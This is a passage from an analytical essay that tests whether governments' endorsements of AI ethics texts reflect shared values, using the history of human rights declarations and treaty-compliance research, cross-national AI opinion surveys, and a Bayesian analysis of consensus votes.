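The AI texts take much of their moral content from human rights. They are too recent for anyone to know how the governments that accepted them will behave in the long run, but researchers have had decades to compare what governments accepted in human rights texts with what they did afterwards. The first of those texts, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, was not legally binding, and neither is UNESCO's Recommendation.

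### The vote of December 1948

The General Assembly voted on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Paris on 10 December 1948. The United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) lists 48 states in favour, none against and eight abstaining. The other two of the 58 members, Honduras and Yemen, did not vote. According to the United Nations Office at Geneva's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights for Children and Youth*, a committee had spent 81 meetings on the draft and considered 168 amendments.

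The eight abstainers were South Africa, Saudi Arabia and six communist states: the Soviet Union, Belarus, Ukraine, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Yugoslavia. Belarus and Ukraine were Soviet republics with their own UN seats, so three of the eight abstentions came from one government.

The United Nations' *Hundred and Eighty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1948) records that Poland and South Africa had nearly opposite worries about a non-binding text. Poland's delegate, Juliusz Katz-Suchy, saw no urgency in adopting principles that no government would have to implement. He also complained that the text ignored people's right to speak their own language, and that its keenest supporters forgot human rights in their colonies. South Africa's delegate, Andrews, feared that others would probably treat the text as the official definition of the rights mentioned in the UN Charter, which would bind the states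 that voted for it as if they had signed a convention.

Andrews also told the Assembly that South African law already gave everyone the fundamental rights, without distinction of race. That May, white voters had elected the government that would build apartheid. WABE's *Boundlessly Idealistic, Universal Declaration Of Human Rights Is Still Resisted* attributes the abstention to the regime's hostility to any condemnation of racial discrimination. That is very likely right, but Andrews instead gave legal arguments and objected to a right to employment, so an explanation of position, though useful, can leave out the main motive.

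According to the United Nations' *183rd plenary meeting* (1948), Yugoslavia's delegate objected that the draft treated people as isolated individuals. By his count, 20 of its 29 articles covered traditional civil and political rights, and he regretted that none protected national minorities.

Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Declaration because it considered some of the rights inconsistent with Islamic law, WABE reports. It also disputed the equality of men and women, according to Malay Mail (2023). Other Muslim delegates disagreed, including Mohammed Zafrullah Khan of Pakistan, who defended the freedom to change one's religion and cited the Koran in support. Egypt voted for the Declaration but stated reservations about that freedom and about marriage between Muslim women and men of other faiths. Its delegate said that he could have kept quiet, but that it was more honest to speak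 because Egypt intended to apply the text. The roll call lists Egypt as a supporter and Saudi Arabia as an abstainer, although they had similar objections.

Many peoples had no vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because they were still under colonial rule. Columbia University's *Preamble section 7* breaks the UN's membership down into 21 countries in the Americas, 16 in Europe, 14 in Asia, four in Africa and three in the Pacific. The African members were Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. South Africa abstained and Egypt stated reservations, so only Ethiopia and Liberia supported the declaration without stating reservations. The text refers to colonies only indirectly. The Soviet Union wanted to name them, Britain objected, and the Assembly settled on an Egyptian delegate's phrase, "territories under their jurisdiction".

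The political scientists Adamantia Pollis and Peter Schwab, quoted by Columbia University, concluded that the Declaration's claim to universality contradicts this history. They were right about who was missing. But delegates from China, Lebanon, the Philippines, India and Pakistan helped draft the text, and Malay Mail credits Hansa Mehta of India with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in its first article. Many former colonies later cited the Declaration in their constitutions, and in 1993 a conference of 171 states in Vienna reaffirmed it by consensus. These later endorsements partly answer the objection, though the one in Vienna has the weaknesses of any text adopted without a vote.

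People have exaggerated the agreement behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, much as they exaggerate the agreement on AI. The Declaration was not a treaty, and a large part of humanity had no delegate present, but the editorial in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) calls it the first international treaty of ethical values that "humanity as a whole" adopted.

### UNESCO's inquiry among thinkers

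In 1947 UNESCO tried to find out whether people from different traditions shared the principles behind human rights, a more direct test than counting the governments that sign treaties. Scholars later treated the result as proof of shared principles. Mark Goodale, an anthropologist at the University of Lausanne, went through the archives and found that the exercise was much smaller than those scholars' accounts suggested.

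According to an article in The UNESCO Courier, UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires to institutions and individuals in March and April 1947, along with a short history of earlier declarations and a list of rights to comment on. About 60 replied, or 35 to 40 per cent. A committee of eight experts met in Paris in June to draw conclusions. Seven were European or American, and the eighth was the Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu.

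Gandhi replied to UNESCO's survey, as did writers on Hindu and Confucian thought. But Leonard Barnes, who wrote about the rights of colonised peoples, was British. Jacques Havet, the French philosopher who ran the project, claimed in 1948 that the answers reflected "nearly all the world's national groups and nearly all ideological approaches". Sixty intellectuals who chose to reply could hardly have represented that range, even if UNESCO had invited a more even mix of people.

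They did not all agree, either. The British critic Herbert Read doubted that universal rights existed, and the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought that criticism had destroyed the theory of natural rights. UNESCO's 1949 book on the inquiry contained 30 replies and an essay that UNESCO had paid a Soviet legal scholar to write. In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale reports finding 22 more replies in the archives, along with letters from people explaining why they refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the time for general resolutions about liberty was over.

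The inquiry had little influence on the Declaration. The UN's Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Declaration, considered UNESCO's report in December 1947 and voted eight to four against circulating it. Goodale writes that most of the commission's members apparently had not known about the survey. But UNESCO had written to the commission's chair that a representative had announced its plans at the commission's first session, and that the two secretariats had been in continuous contact since. Both accounts may be true, since secretariats often know things that delegates have missed or forgotten.

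Scholars rediscovered the survey in the late 1990s, when critics were calling human rights a Western idea. Goodale recalls a political theorist telling him in Berlin in 2005 that UNESCO had proved the principles were present in every culture. He finds this implausible and calls it a myth in *The Myth of Universality* (2018). But he thinks the replies to the survey covered a wider range of opinion than the commission did.

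The best-known remark from this episode comes from Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who wrote the introduction to UNESCO's book. According to the Catholic Herald, he recalled that people with opposed ideologies, when explaining how they had drawn up a list of rights together, said they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. National Catholic Register's *Human Rights and the Truth About Man* (2019) instead attributes this answer to Maritain himself and applies it to the Declaration that the UN adopted.

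Maritain thought that people could share convictions about how to act without sharing a theory, and many later philosophers have agreed. That is encouraging up to a point for an AI designer, who needs to settle what a system should do more than why. But the reasons begin to matter when two rights conflict or a new case comes up. Two people can agree for years on a list of rights that includes free speech without discovering that they value it for different reasons. If one values it because it helps voters choose a government and the other values it as part of personal autonomy, the first may accept limits on commercial advertising that the second rejects.

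The American Anthropological Association doubted that even the list of rights would be universal. Its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) grew out of a draft that the anthropologist Melville Herskovits had sent to UNESCO. It argued that people learn their standards from the culture they grow up in and that science cannot rank cultures, so a declaration based on the values of Western Europe and America would be local even if it was called universal.

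This seems to leave an outsider with no grounds for condemning Nazi Germany. The association tried to avoid that result by suggesting that people under an oppressive government could appeal to deeper values in their own culture. But this concedes that a government may not speak for its culture, which makes a UN vote weak evidence in either direction. The association later changed its mind and adopted a declaration supporting human rights in 1999.

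### What governments did after they ratified

Between 1965 and 1989 the UN General Assembly adopted treaties on racial discrimination, civil and political rights, economic and social rights, discrimination against women, torture, and children's rights. Most governments ratified most of them, so researchers could test whether ratification predicted better conduct.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the American legal scholar Oona Hathaway, was the first large study of whether countries that ratify human rights treaties have better human rights records. It used data on 166 countries over nearly 40 years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better records than countries that had not, but the difference mostly disappeared when she accounted for factors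 such as wealth and democracy, which also tend to go with better records. In several comparisons, the countries that had ratified did worse than expected after this adjustment. Full democracies were a partial exception.

Hathaway's explanation was that a government announces a position by ratifying a treaty, and other governments reward the announcement because they cannot easily check the government's conduct. Once rewarded, it may face less pressure to change that conduct.

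Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found a similar pattern in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). They looked at killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment by governments from 1976 to 1999. Governments that had ratified more treaties did not repress less, and sometimes repressed more. They called this a "paradox of empty promises" because the treaties still seemed to help indirectly. Governments repressed less where more of their citizens belonged to international non-governmental organisations, which could use the treaties to shame them.

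Beth Simmons, a political scientist, thought that averages across all countries hid the important effects. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), she first modelled why governments ratify, to separate the effect of a treaty from the kind of government that joins one. She then asked who would use the treaty at home. People in a stable dictatorship have good reason to invoke it but no independent court to take it to, while people in a stable democracy have the courts but usually less need. Simmons found the largest improvements in countries that were moving towards democracy or had some experience of it. Her measures included torture, fair trials, religious freedom and girls' schooling.

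Preparing to ratify a treaty can change a country's laws, as it did in Japan. Parliament passed a law on equal opportunity in employment in 1985, largely because the government needed one to ratify the convention on discrimination against women. The first version was weak and only asked employers to try to treat women equally in hiring and promotion, but activists now had a law they could work to improve, and parliament strengthened it in 1997.

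Simmons also sorted governments into three groups. Sincere ratifiers believe in a treaty and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers don't believe in it, but join because their neighbours have or because they expect to escape the consequences. False negatives accept the treaty's values but don't ratify. The United States, for example, has never ratified the conventions on women and on children, partly because ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. This is not usually taken as evidence that Americans care less about children than people in the nearly 200 countries that did ratify. A list of ratifications therefore includes some governments that don't share a treaty's values and omits some that do.

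### Changing standards of reporting

Most of the scores in the early studies came from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, which researchers converted into numbers. Over the years, both organizations gained better access and more local informants, and they began to count as abuse some practices that they would once have ignored. Researchers took a long time to notice the problem this created for the scores.

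Suppose the police in one country tortured 1,000 prisoners in 1985 and monitors documented 100 of the cases. In 2005 they tortured 500 and monitors documented 200. Torture fell by half while the documented cases doubled. If the government had ratified the convention against torture in between, a researcher who relied on the documented cases would conclude that ratification had made matters worse.

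Christopher Fariss, a political scientist, tried to correct for this in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). He combined the scores from annual reports with records of mass killings that researchers compile afterwards and revise when new evidence appears. His statistical model treated those records as more consistent over time and allowed the standard behind the annual reports to become stricter. His estimates for 1949 to 2010 showed that governments had treated people better since about 1980, whereas the uncorrected scores showed little change. With the corrected scores, the link between ratifying the torture convention and governments' conduct also switched from negative to positive. In a 2018 article, he found positive links for other human rights treaties.

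David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) replied that the improvement depended on which abuses were measured. Mass killings have become rarer, but a government can stop massacring people and go on torturing them, so a model that relies heavily on data about killings may overstate progress on other abuses. This objection is serious, and Fariss's corrected scores are probably not final. But his argument weakens the earlier finding enough that the claim that ratification is associated with worse conduct now needs qualification.

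A positive link between ratification and better human rights practices would not show that treaties cause the improvement. A new democratic government may ratify the torture convention and retrain its police in the same year because it objects to torture. Ratification would still be useful to someone studying values, since it would be a sign of what the government believes even if the treaty itself had no effect.

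The broadest recent review, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022) by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is less encouraging. It gathered 224 studies of treaties of every kind and statistically combined the 82 of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked as intended. For human rights and the other subjects, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to help. The review includes human rights studies from before and after Fariss's correction, so its average for them probably reflects some of the bias he described. That bias is less likely to explain the finding about enforcement, which is relevant to AI because the AI texts contain almost no enforcement mechanisms.

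### The convention on discrimination against women

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979, has 189 parties. If signatures were enough to show that a value is universal, equality between the sexes would have one of the strongest claims.

A state that joins a treaty can usually make a *reservation*, a formal statement that it does not accept some provision or accepts it only in part. Governments have made many reservations to this convention. When Saudi Arabia ratified it in 2000, it said it would not be bound by any term that contradicted Islamic law, but did not specify which terms those were. Saudi women could not legally drive until 2018. Egypt made reservations to Article 2, the basic commitment to end discrimination, and to Article 16, on equality in marriage. India declared that it would not interfere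 in the personal affairs of any community without that community's initiative and consent, which left religious family law largely alone. The United Kingdom exempted the succession to the throne.

These reservations are not equally important. Britain could keep a rule that favoured princes over princesses and still have effective equality law, but a government that makes equality conditional on an unspecified body of religious law has promised very little. The convention forbids reservations that are incompatible with its purpose, and several European governments objected to Saudi Arabia's on that ground. They nevertheless accepted Saudi Arabia as one of the 189 parties, although it still held the view that had led it to abstain in 1948.

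The convention on women has still done more than this history suggests. In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Yonatan Lupu estimated each country's willingness to make commitments from all the treaties it had joined, then compared ratifiers with similar countries that had not ratified. He found that the convention improved respect for women's rights, while the treaties on torture and on civil and political rights had no clear effect. Countries can also withdraw their reservations. Morocco withdrew its reservations on marriage and children's nationality in 2011, after years of campaigning by women's groups and a reform of its family law.

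A treaty with contested content can change conduct, and a government may come to accept more of it than it did when it joined. But the original ratification is still not good evidence of agreement about what equality requires. A designer who took 189 ratifications as an instruction to treat husbands and wives equally in advice about inheritance would be relying on some governments that had refused in writing to accept that requirement.

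### What carries over to the AI texts

Governments probably also endorse AI agreements strategically, and are likely to do so more often than with human rights treaties. If they ratify binding treaties for appearances, they have even less reason to hesitate over a recommendation or an unopposed resolution. The number of governments that endorse an AI text is therefore a worse guide to sincere support than the number that ratify a human rights treaty, which is not a very good guide either.

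The effects Simmons found are less likely to carry over to AI agreements, because they depended on people who could invoke a treaty in court or use it to press for a new law. Activists can cite UNESCO's Recommendation when lobbying a minister, but someone wronged by an algorithm usually cannot sue under it. The Council of Europe's convention could eventually support such lawsuits, though so far only the EU has ratified it.

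On the other hand, a voluntary text can lead to binding obligations, as Andrews feared in 1948. A UN conference in Tehran proclaimed in 1968 that the Universal Declaration was an obligation for all members of the international community, and two binding covenants that covered most of its contents came into force in 1976. Governments that accept AI principles today with little obligation may face much more demanding ones in 2050.

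Compliance with AI agreements will also be harder to check than compliance with human rights treaties. Torture has a legal definition, and a researcher can try to count the victims. To count violations of fairness in AI, someone would first have to decide whether fairness means equal approval rates or equal error rates across groups, and governments have not made that choice. Companies, often foreign ones, also make many of the relevant decisions, whereas torture in a police station is committed by a government's own employees. A ministry in Nairobi could sincerely want chatbots to respect privacy but have little influence over how an American developer stores conversations.

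Fariss's problem will probably affect AI agreements too. Governments and researchers are only starting to record harm from AI systems, and the countries that look hardest will report the most. A government that accepts UNESCO's assessment and honestly lists its failures could easily look worse than one that keeps no records.

All these studies measure conduct, which is an imperfect guide to values. Police may torture prisoners against the wishes of a government too weak to stop them, and a government may behave well only because it needs foreign aid. But when a government has the power to change a practice, has promised to change it and does nothing for 20 years, its promise is very poor evidence of what it values. It gives much better evidence when it follows a rule to its own disadvantage and nobody could have forced it to.

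## Whether governments speak for their populations

If a government means what it signs and keeps its word for decades, its record shows what its ministers and officials believe. Inferring a worldwide consensus among people from such records requires the third of the four assumptions set out at the start, that populations share the values their governments accept.

### One state, one vote

Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 97 least populous members form a majority of the Assembly but together have less than 5 per cent of the world's people. This matters mainly in divided votes, because when nearly every state agrees, the large countries are on the same side as the small ones. The Russian draft of November 2026 won 58 per cent of the yes and no votes, but the margin would have been much wider if votes were weighted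 by population, because China and India both voted yes.

Weighting votes by population would still attribute each government's view to everyone in its country. When China accepted UNESCO's statement against mass surveillance, it did so on behalf of both the Uyghurs of Xinjiang and the police who were tracking them. The *Democracy Report 2025*, from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, classed 91 of 179 countries as autocracies. An autocrat may share his people's values, but they cannot vote him out if he doesn't.

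Elections are only limited evidence that a government's position on AI reflects its population's views. Few voters choose a party for its position on algorithmic bias, and diplomats then bargain over the winning party's position. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024 and voted against the AI Panel in February 2026, although its population changed very little in between.

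Elected governments also sometimes commit their countries to moral rules that most voters reject. Britain ratified a European ban on the peacetime death penalty in 1999, when most people surveyed still supported hanging. Support did not fall below half in the annual British Social Attitudes survey until 2014. Anyone who inferred British values from the ratification would have been wrong for about 15 years, although the public eventually moved towards the government's position.

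### The authority to commit a country

The case for relying on states anyway is that only they can make binding commitments on behalf of a population. Under the general law of treaties, a head of government or foreign minister can bind a country without showing proof of authorization, and the obligation still holds after the next election. People who tell a pollster that they value privacy make no such commitment. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) adds that the UN is the only forum where every member country has an equal seat. A country that imports all its AI may have no other influence over the technology.

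The available alternatives also have problems. In July 2026 the UN launched a commission on AI whose more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that academics and civil society groups had no place on it, and that critics thought it would leave out the people who first notice when the technology fails. A commission of campaigners would have a different weakness, since no electorate chose them.

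These are good reasons to let governments negotiate rules, but a government can have the authority to commit people without knowing what they believe. A union leader who signs a pay deal binds the members who voted against it, but the deal doesn't show that they liked it. An AI designer could still adopt the states' list because states have the right to decide, whatever their citizens think. That argument would rest on legitimacy rather than shared values, and Gabriel's doubts about leaving such choices to whoever governs a territory would apply to it. Davies argues in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that decisions about AI will lack legitimacy, and risk a public backlash, unless the people affected help to shape them.

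A better defence is that governments can work out what their people's values imply for a subject most people have not studied. Someone who has never heard of a language model can still object to the police following her around. This is true, but the government is then interpreting her values, and it has interests of its own.

### What governments and everyone else asked for in 2026

The UN came close to directly comparing governments' views with other people's when it prepared the first Global Dialogue, the AI forum that the General Assembly created in 2025. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input* announced that anyone could send a written submission until 30 April 2026. Governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals from every UN regional group sent more than 1,500 submissions, according to the United Nations (2026).

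The UN's own summary is in an ITU press release, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies and helped to organise the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability, human oversight and the social, ethical and cultural effects of AI also ranked high. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

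On its face, this suggests that governments mainly want training and computing power, while their populations mainly want protection. If so, the General Assembly's two resolutions, which both begin with digital divides, reflect the priorities of governments more than those of the public.

The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The respondents selected themselves, and someone who fills in a UN form about AI governance is unlikely to be typical of their country. The form also covered something narrower than values. According to the OECD (2026), which published its own answers, respondents could choose up to four of seven themes as priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A ministry could therefore choose both capacity-building and safety. The OECD explained that it chose themes based on what it could contribute, and others probably did the same. For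 example, a government might choose capacity-building because it can fund a computing centre, while a university laboratory might choose safety because it is better placed to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Geography may also explain part of the gap. Most UN members are developing countries, but the researchers and companies that responded may have come disproportionately from rich ones. In that case the rankings would show a difference between poor and rich countries, and a Kenyan ministry might still agree with most Kenyans. We can't tell from the rankings, because ITU announced the order of the themes without breaking it down by country.

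Safety and capacity-building do not really conflict either. Bąk and colleagues, who are not government officials, call capacity-building the foundation of AI governance, because a regulator without trained staff cannot evaluate a model or check it for bias. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* also asked states to commit to capacity development, provided that it included the capacity to protect human rights. Some governments may have meant the same kind of capacity, while others may have wanted data centres.

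Governments' statements in Geneva fit their ranking. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, or in the statements of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay cited human rights law. Access to the technology was the recurring theme. Japan has signed a treaty on AI and human rights, so leaving these terms out of one speech does not show that a government rejects them. The Dialogue's co-chairs nevertheless listed respect for human rights, especially the protection of children, among four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

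Access came up again at the General Assembly in September, when Pakistan backed calls to slow the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A government can share safety researchers' fears and still worry more about unequal access to AI.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys avoid self-selection if the pollsters choose respondents at random. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between January and April 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States by telephone, face to face or, in Australia, mostly online. In the United States, it surveyed 3,605 people in March and 5,023 in June.

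The pollsters asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned, more excited, or equally concerned and excited. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned, 42 per cent felt both equally, and 16 per cent were more excited. The pollsters also asked whether people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives percentages of adults for seven of the countries.

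| Country | More concerned than excited | Trust own country | Trust EU | Trust US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19 | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Germany | 29 | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 50 | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 28 | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Brazil | 48 | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Greece | 47 | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |

In nine of the 25 countries, at most half of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI. Four of the nine (France, Italy, Japan and the United States) belong to the G7 and helped write the Hiroshima code. Far more Nigerians trusted the United States or China to regulate AI than trusted their own country.

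The question was about effectiveness, not values, so a Greek might think that her government wants the right things but will fail to get them. The answers also depend on politics. Supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries, and 54 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States, compared with 36 per cent on the Democratic side. India's 89 per cent may reflect the government's popularity as much as views on AI.

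Many people had no considered opinion on AI for their government to represent. In India 14 per cent of people had heard or read a lot about AI, and in Kenya 12 per cent had. In both countries fewer than half had heard even a little. About a quarter of Indians did not answer the question about whether AI made them concerned or excited. India had sponsored the American resolution on AI a year before the survey, so its government was, at least on the details, deciding for its citizens rather than reporting what they thought.

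*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Seventy per cent believed that AI needs regulation, 83 per cent expected it to bring a wide range of benefits and 46 per cent were willing to trust it (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*). Only 43 per cent thought existing rules adequate (Jersey Finance, *Global Study*).

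The researchers used online panels, which leave out people without internet access. This may partly explain why 66 per cent of their respondents said they used AI regularly, which is hard to reconcile with the low awareness Poushter and colleagues found in India and Kenya. The 70 per cent figure is good evidence that people who are online want rules for AI, but it does not show that they want the same rules.

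The median across the 25 countries in the Pew survey gives Greece and India equal weight, as the General Assembly does, despite India's much larger population. The survey also omits China, Russia, and every Arab country. Where the police punish dissent, even a random sample of people may not answer honestly about the government.

### Moral choices across countries

Questions about concern and trust reveal little about what people think an AI system should do. The largest attempt to ask people this is now old. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) describes a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom it should kill. The choice might be between two elderly pedestrians and a child, or between someone crossing legally and someone crossing against the lights. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million such decisions.

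People in most places preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three broad clusters and found that the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that included many East Asian and Muslim-majority countries. Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes favoured people of high status more.

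Visitors to the site were volunteers with internet access, and many were young men with a university education, so their countries' populations might have answered differently. For example, most visitors were young, which might partly explain the preference for sparing the young.

If people do prefer to spare the young, that preference fits poorly with what governments have adopted. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, people have equal dignity regardless of age, and in 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government said that self-driving cars must not choose between victims by age. But the Moral Machine website forced people to choose whom to spare. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that when people could also say that the car should treat the old and the young equally, most of them did. The official texts may therefore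 be closer to public opinion on this question than the website's 40 million decisions suggest.

### Where publics agree more than diplomats, and where they agree less

People in different countries are closer in their general attitude to AI than their governments are. No more than 29 per cent of people in any of the 25 countries said they were mainly excited about AI, and most of the online respondents in the Melbourne study wanted regulation. Governments disagree even about whether the UN should appoint a panel to summarise the research. Much of that dispute is about institutions and national advantage, which most citizens have little reason to care about.

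Some widely held values are also missing from the agreements. The General Assembly's resolutions on AI do not mention democracy. When Afrobarometer, an African research network, surveyed 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023, about two-thirds of respondents preferred democracy to any other kind of government. They may have understood the word differently, but a text that leaves it out because some governments object does not reflect their support for it.

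People in different countries agree much less about who should make the rules. Seventy-nine per cent of Nigerians trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 7 per cent of Japanese. People within the same country disagree too. In Germany, 43 per cent of people with a favourable view of the far-right party AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the right trusted the United States, but only 15 per cent of those on the left did. A large part of a country's population therefore probably disagrees with whatever its government says at the UN about foreign regulators.

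The widest differences are on the moral questions that the adopted texts avoid. In *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (2020), Jacob Poushter and Nicholas Kent reported that 94 per cent of Swedes thought society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7 per cent of Nigerians. When the Swedish and Nigerian governments argue openly about this subject, they do speak for most of their people. UNESCO's phrase "any other grounds" leaves open whether sexual orientation is covered, but a chatbot that has to advise a gay teenager in Lagos needs an answer to that question.

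## How strongly the agreements support a claim of shared values

A government may accept a text on AI because it believes in it, because it stands to gain, or because it does not care. Its acceptance is good evidence that it holds the values in the text only if it would probably have refused had it not held them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is.

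### What one government's assent adds

Let *p* be the probability, before any evidence from AI diplomacy, that a government shares the values in a text. Let *a* be the probability that it takes some step, such as letting the text pass, if it shares them, and *b* the probability that it takes the same step if it does not. Once it has taken the step, the probability that it shares the values is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

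The figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates from data. Each row starts from *p* = 0.50.

| What the government does | Probability if it shares the values | Probability if it does not | Revised probability that it shares them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets a text pass by consensus | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Objects openly to the text | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Ratifies a costly treaty | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
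| Does not ratify the treaty | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Nearly every government would join the consensus whether or not it held the values, so joining is almost no evidence that it does. Ratifying the treaty is strong evidence, because a government that holds the values is four times as likely to ratify as one that does not.

Other assumptions would change the numbers. If one in five of the governments that reject the values would object openly, instead of one in 20, the probability that a silent government holds the values would still be only 0.55. The treaty figures may be too generous, since the studies of human rights treaties suggest that many governments ratify for appearances. If a government without the values had a 0.30 chance of ratifying, the probability that a ratifying government holds them would be 0.57 instead of 0.80.

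The second row shows that an open objection can be much more informative than an assent. Russia and Iran's attempt to delete the precedence of human rights from UNESCO's paragraph on customs is therefore better evidence than their decision to let the Recommendation pass. But this holds only if the objection is about values. A government that dislikes UN bodies might vote against the AI Panel whatever it thinks about fairness or privacy. In that case *a* and *b* are equal, and the vote should not change anyone's estimate.

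### Why 193 assents are not 193 observations

A defender of the consensus could say that 193 small pieces of evidence add up to a lot. Suppose that 96 of the 193 governments reject the values. With the table's figures, the chance that no government objects is then about 52 times smaller than if all 193 share the values, because (0.99/0.95)⁹⁶ is about 52. If no government objected, that would be strong evidence for universal agreement over an even split.

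This calculation assumes that each government decides independently, but at the UN most do not. When the General Assembly created the AI Panel, Iraq spoke for more than 130 developing countries and Denmark for the 27 members of the EU, so two delegates spoke for about four-fifths of UN members. A small mission with no AI specialist will usually follow its group's coordinator, and a member that dislikes a clause has to object within its own group first.

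The standard statistical correction for this kind of dependence treats *n* observations with an average correlation of *r* with one another as equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce 193 governments to fewer than ten. With ten independent groups, silence would favour universal agreement over rejection by five of them by only (0.99/0.95)⁵, or about 1.2 to 1.

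Bloc positions are some evidence of shared values, because member governments have to agree on them, sometimes after long arguments. But those arguments usually take place in private, so outsiders learn the result without learning how many members wanted it.

Negotiators also choose wording to avoid objections. When someone threatens to object to a phrase, the negotiators often remove it, as they removed sexual orientation from UNESCO's list, and everyone accepts what is left. By the time a text comes up for adoption, it is almost certain that no one will object, and the lack of objections shows that the drafters found wording everyone could accept.

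### A small but real consensus

It is more defensible to claim that governments agree on a short list of protections, each government for its own reasons, than that they agree on everything an AI system should do. On this view, designers can build on the list. Human rights are usually proposed as the protections it should contain.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel considers human rights as a basis for alignment and sees a trade-off in choosing which rights to use. Negative rights, such as the right not to be tortured, have wide support, but they only rule out actions, leaving designers without guidance on what a system should aim for. Positive rights, such as those to food and health care, would supply goals but have much less support in practice. Human rights doctrine also mainly concerns what a state owes to individuals, so someone still has to work out what it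 requires of an assistant built by a company.

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) described what a worldwide agreement on rights would look like. People with incompatible beliefs about God and human nature would agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why those norms were right. Taylor thought this "unforced consensus" was possible, but he was not sure that everyone could accept the norms if they were expressed as rights.

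Taylor pointed out that "I have a right to life" means more than "it is wrong to kill me." A right belongs to its holder, who has a part in enforcing it and can in principle waive it. Many societies have protected people without treating that protection as something each person owns. Some Asian critics, such as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, saw the legal culture around rights as a threat to community. Taylor suggested separating the legal forms from the Western philosophy of the individual behind them, since other societies might accept one more readily without the other. He suspected that both would need to change.

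UNESCO's negotiators replaced the "right to be aware" of an algorithmic decision with a statement that people should be informed. They acted more out of legal caution than because of cultural differences, but governments that objected to the right still accepted the norm. People affected by these decisions lost some control, because a right is easier to insist on than a recommendation.

In *Minimalism About Human Rights*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen (2004) argued that worldwide agreement need not be minimal in content. He was answering Michael Ignatieff, who had argued that rights can win universal assent only if they protect little more than bodily security. Cohen agreed that a global list of rights should not depend on any one religion or philosophy, but he denied that the list must therefore be short. That would follow only if one looked for what existing traditions already share and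 treated those traditions as fixed.

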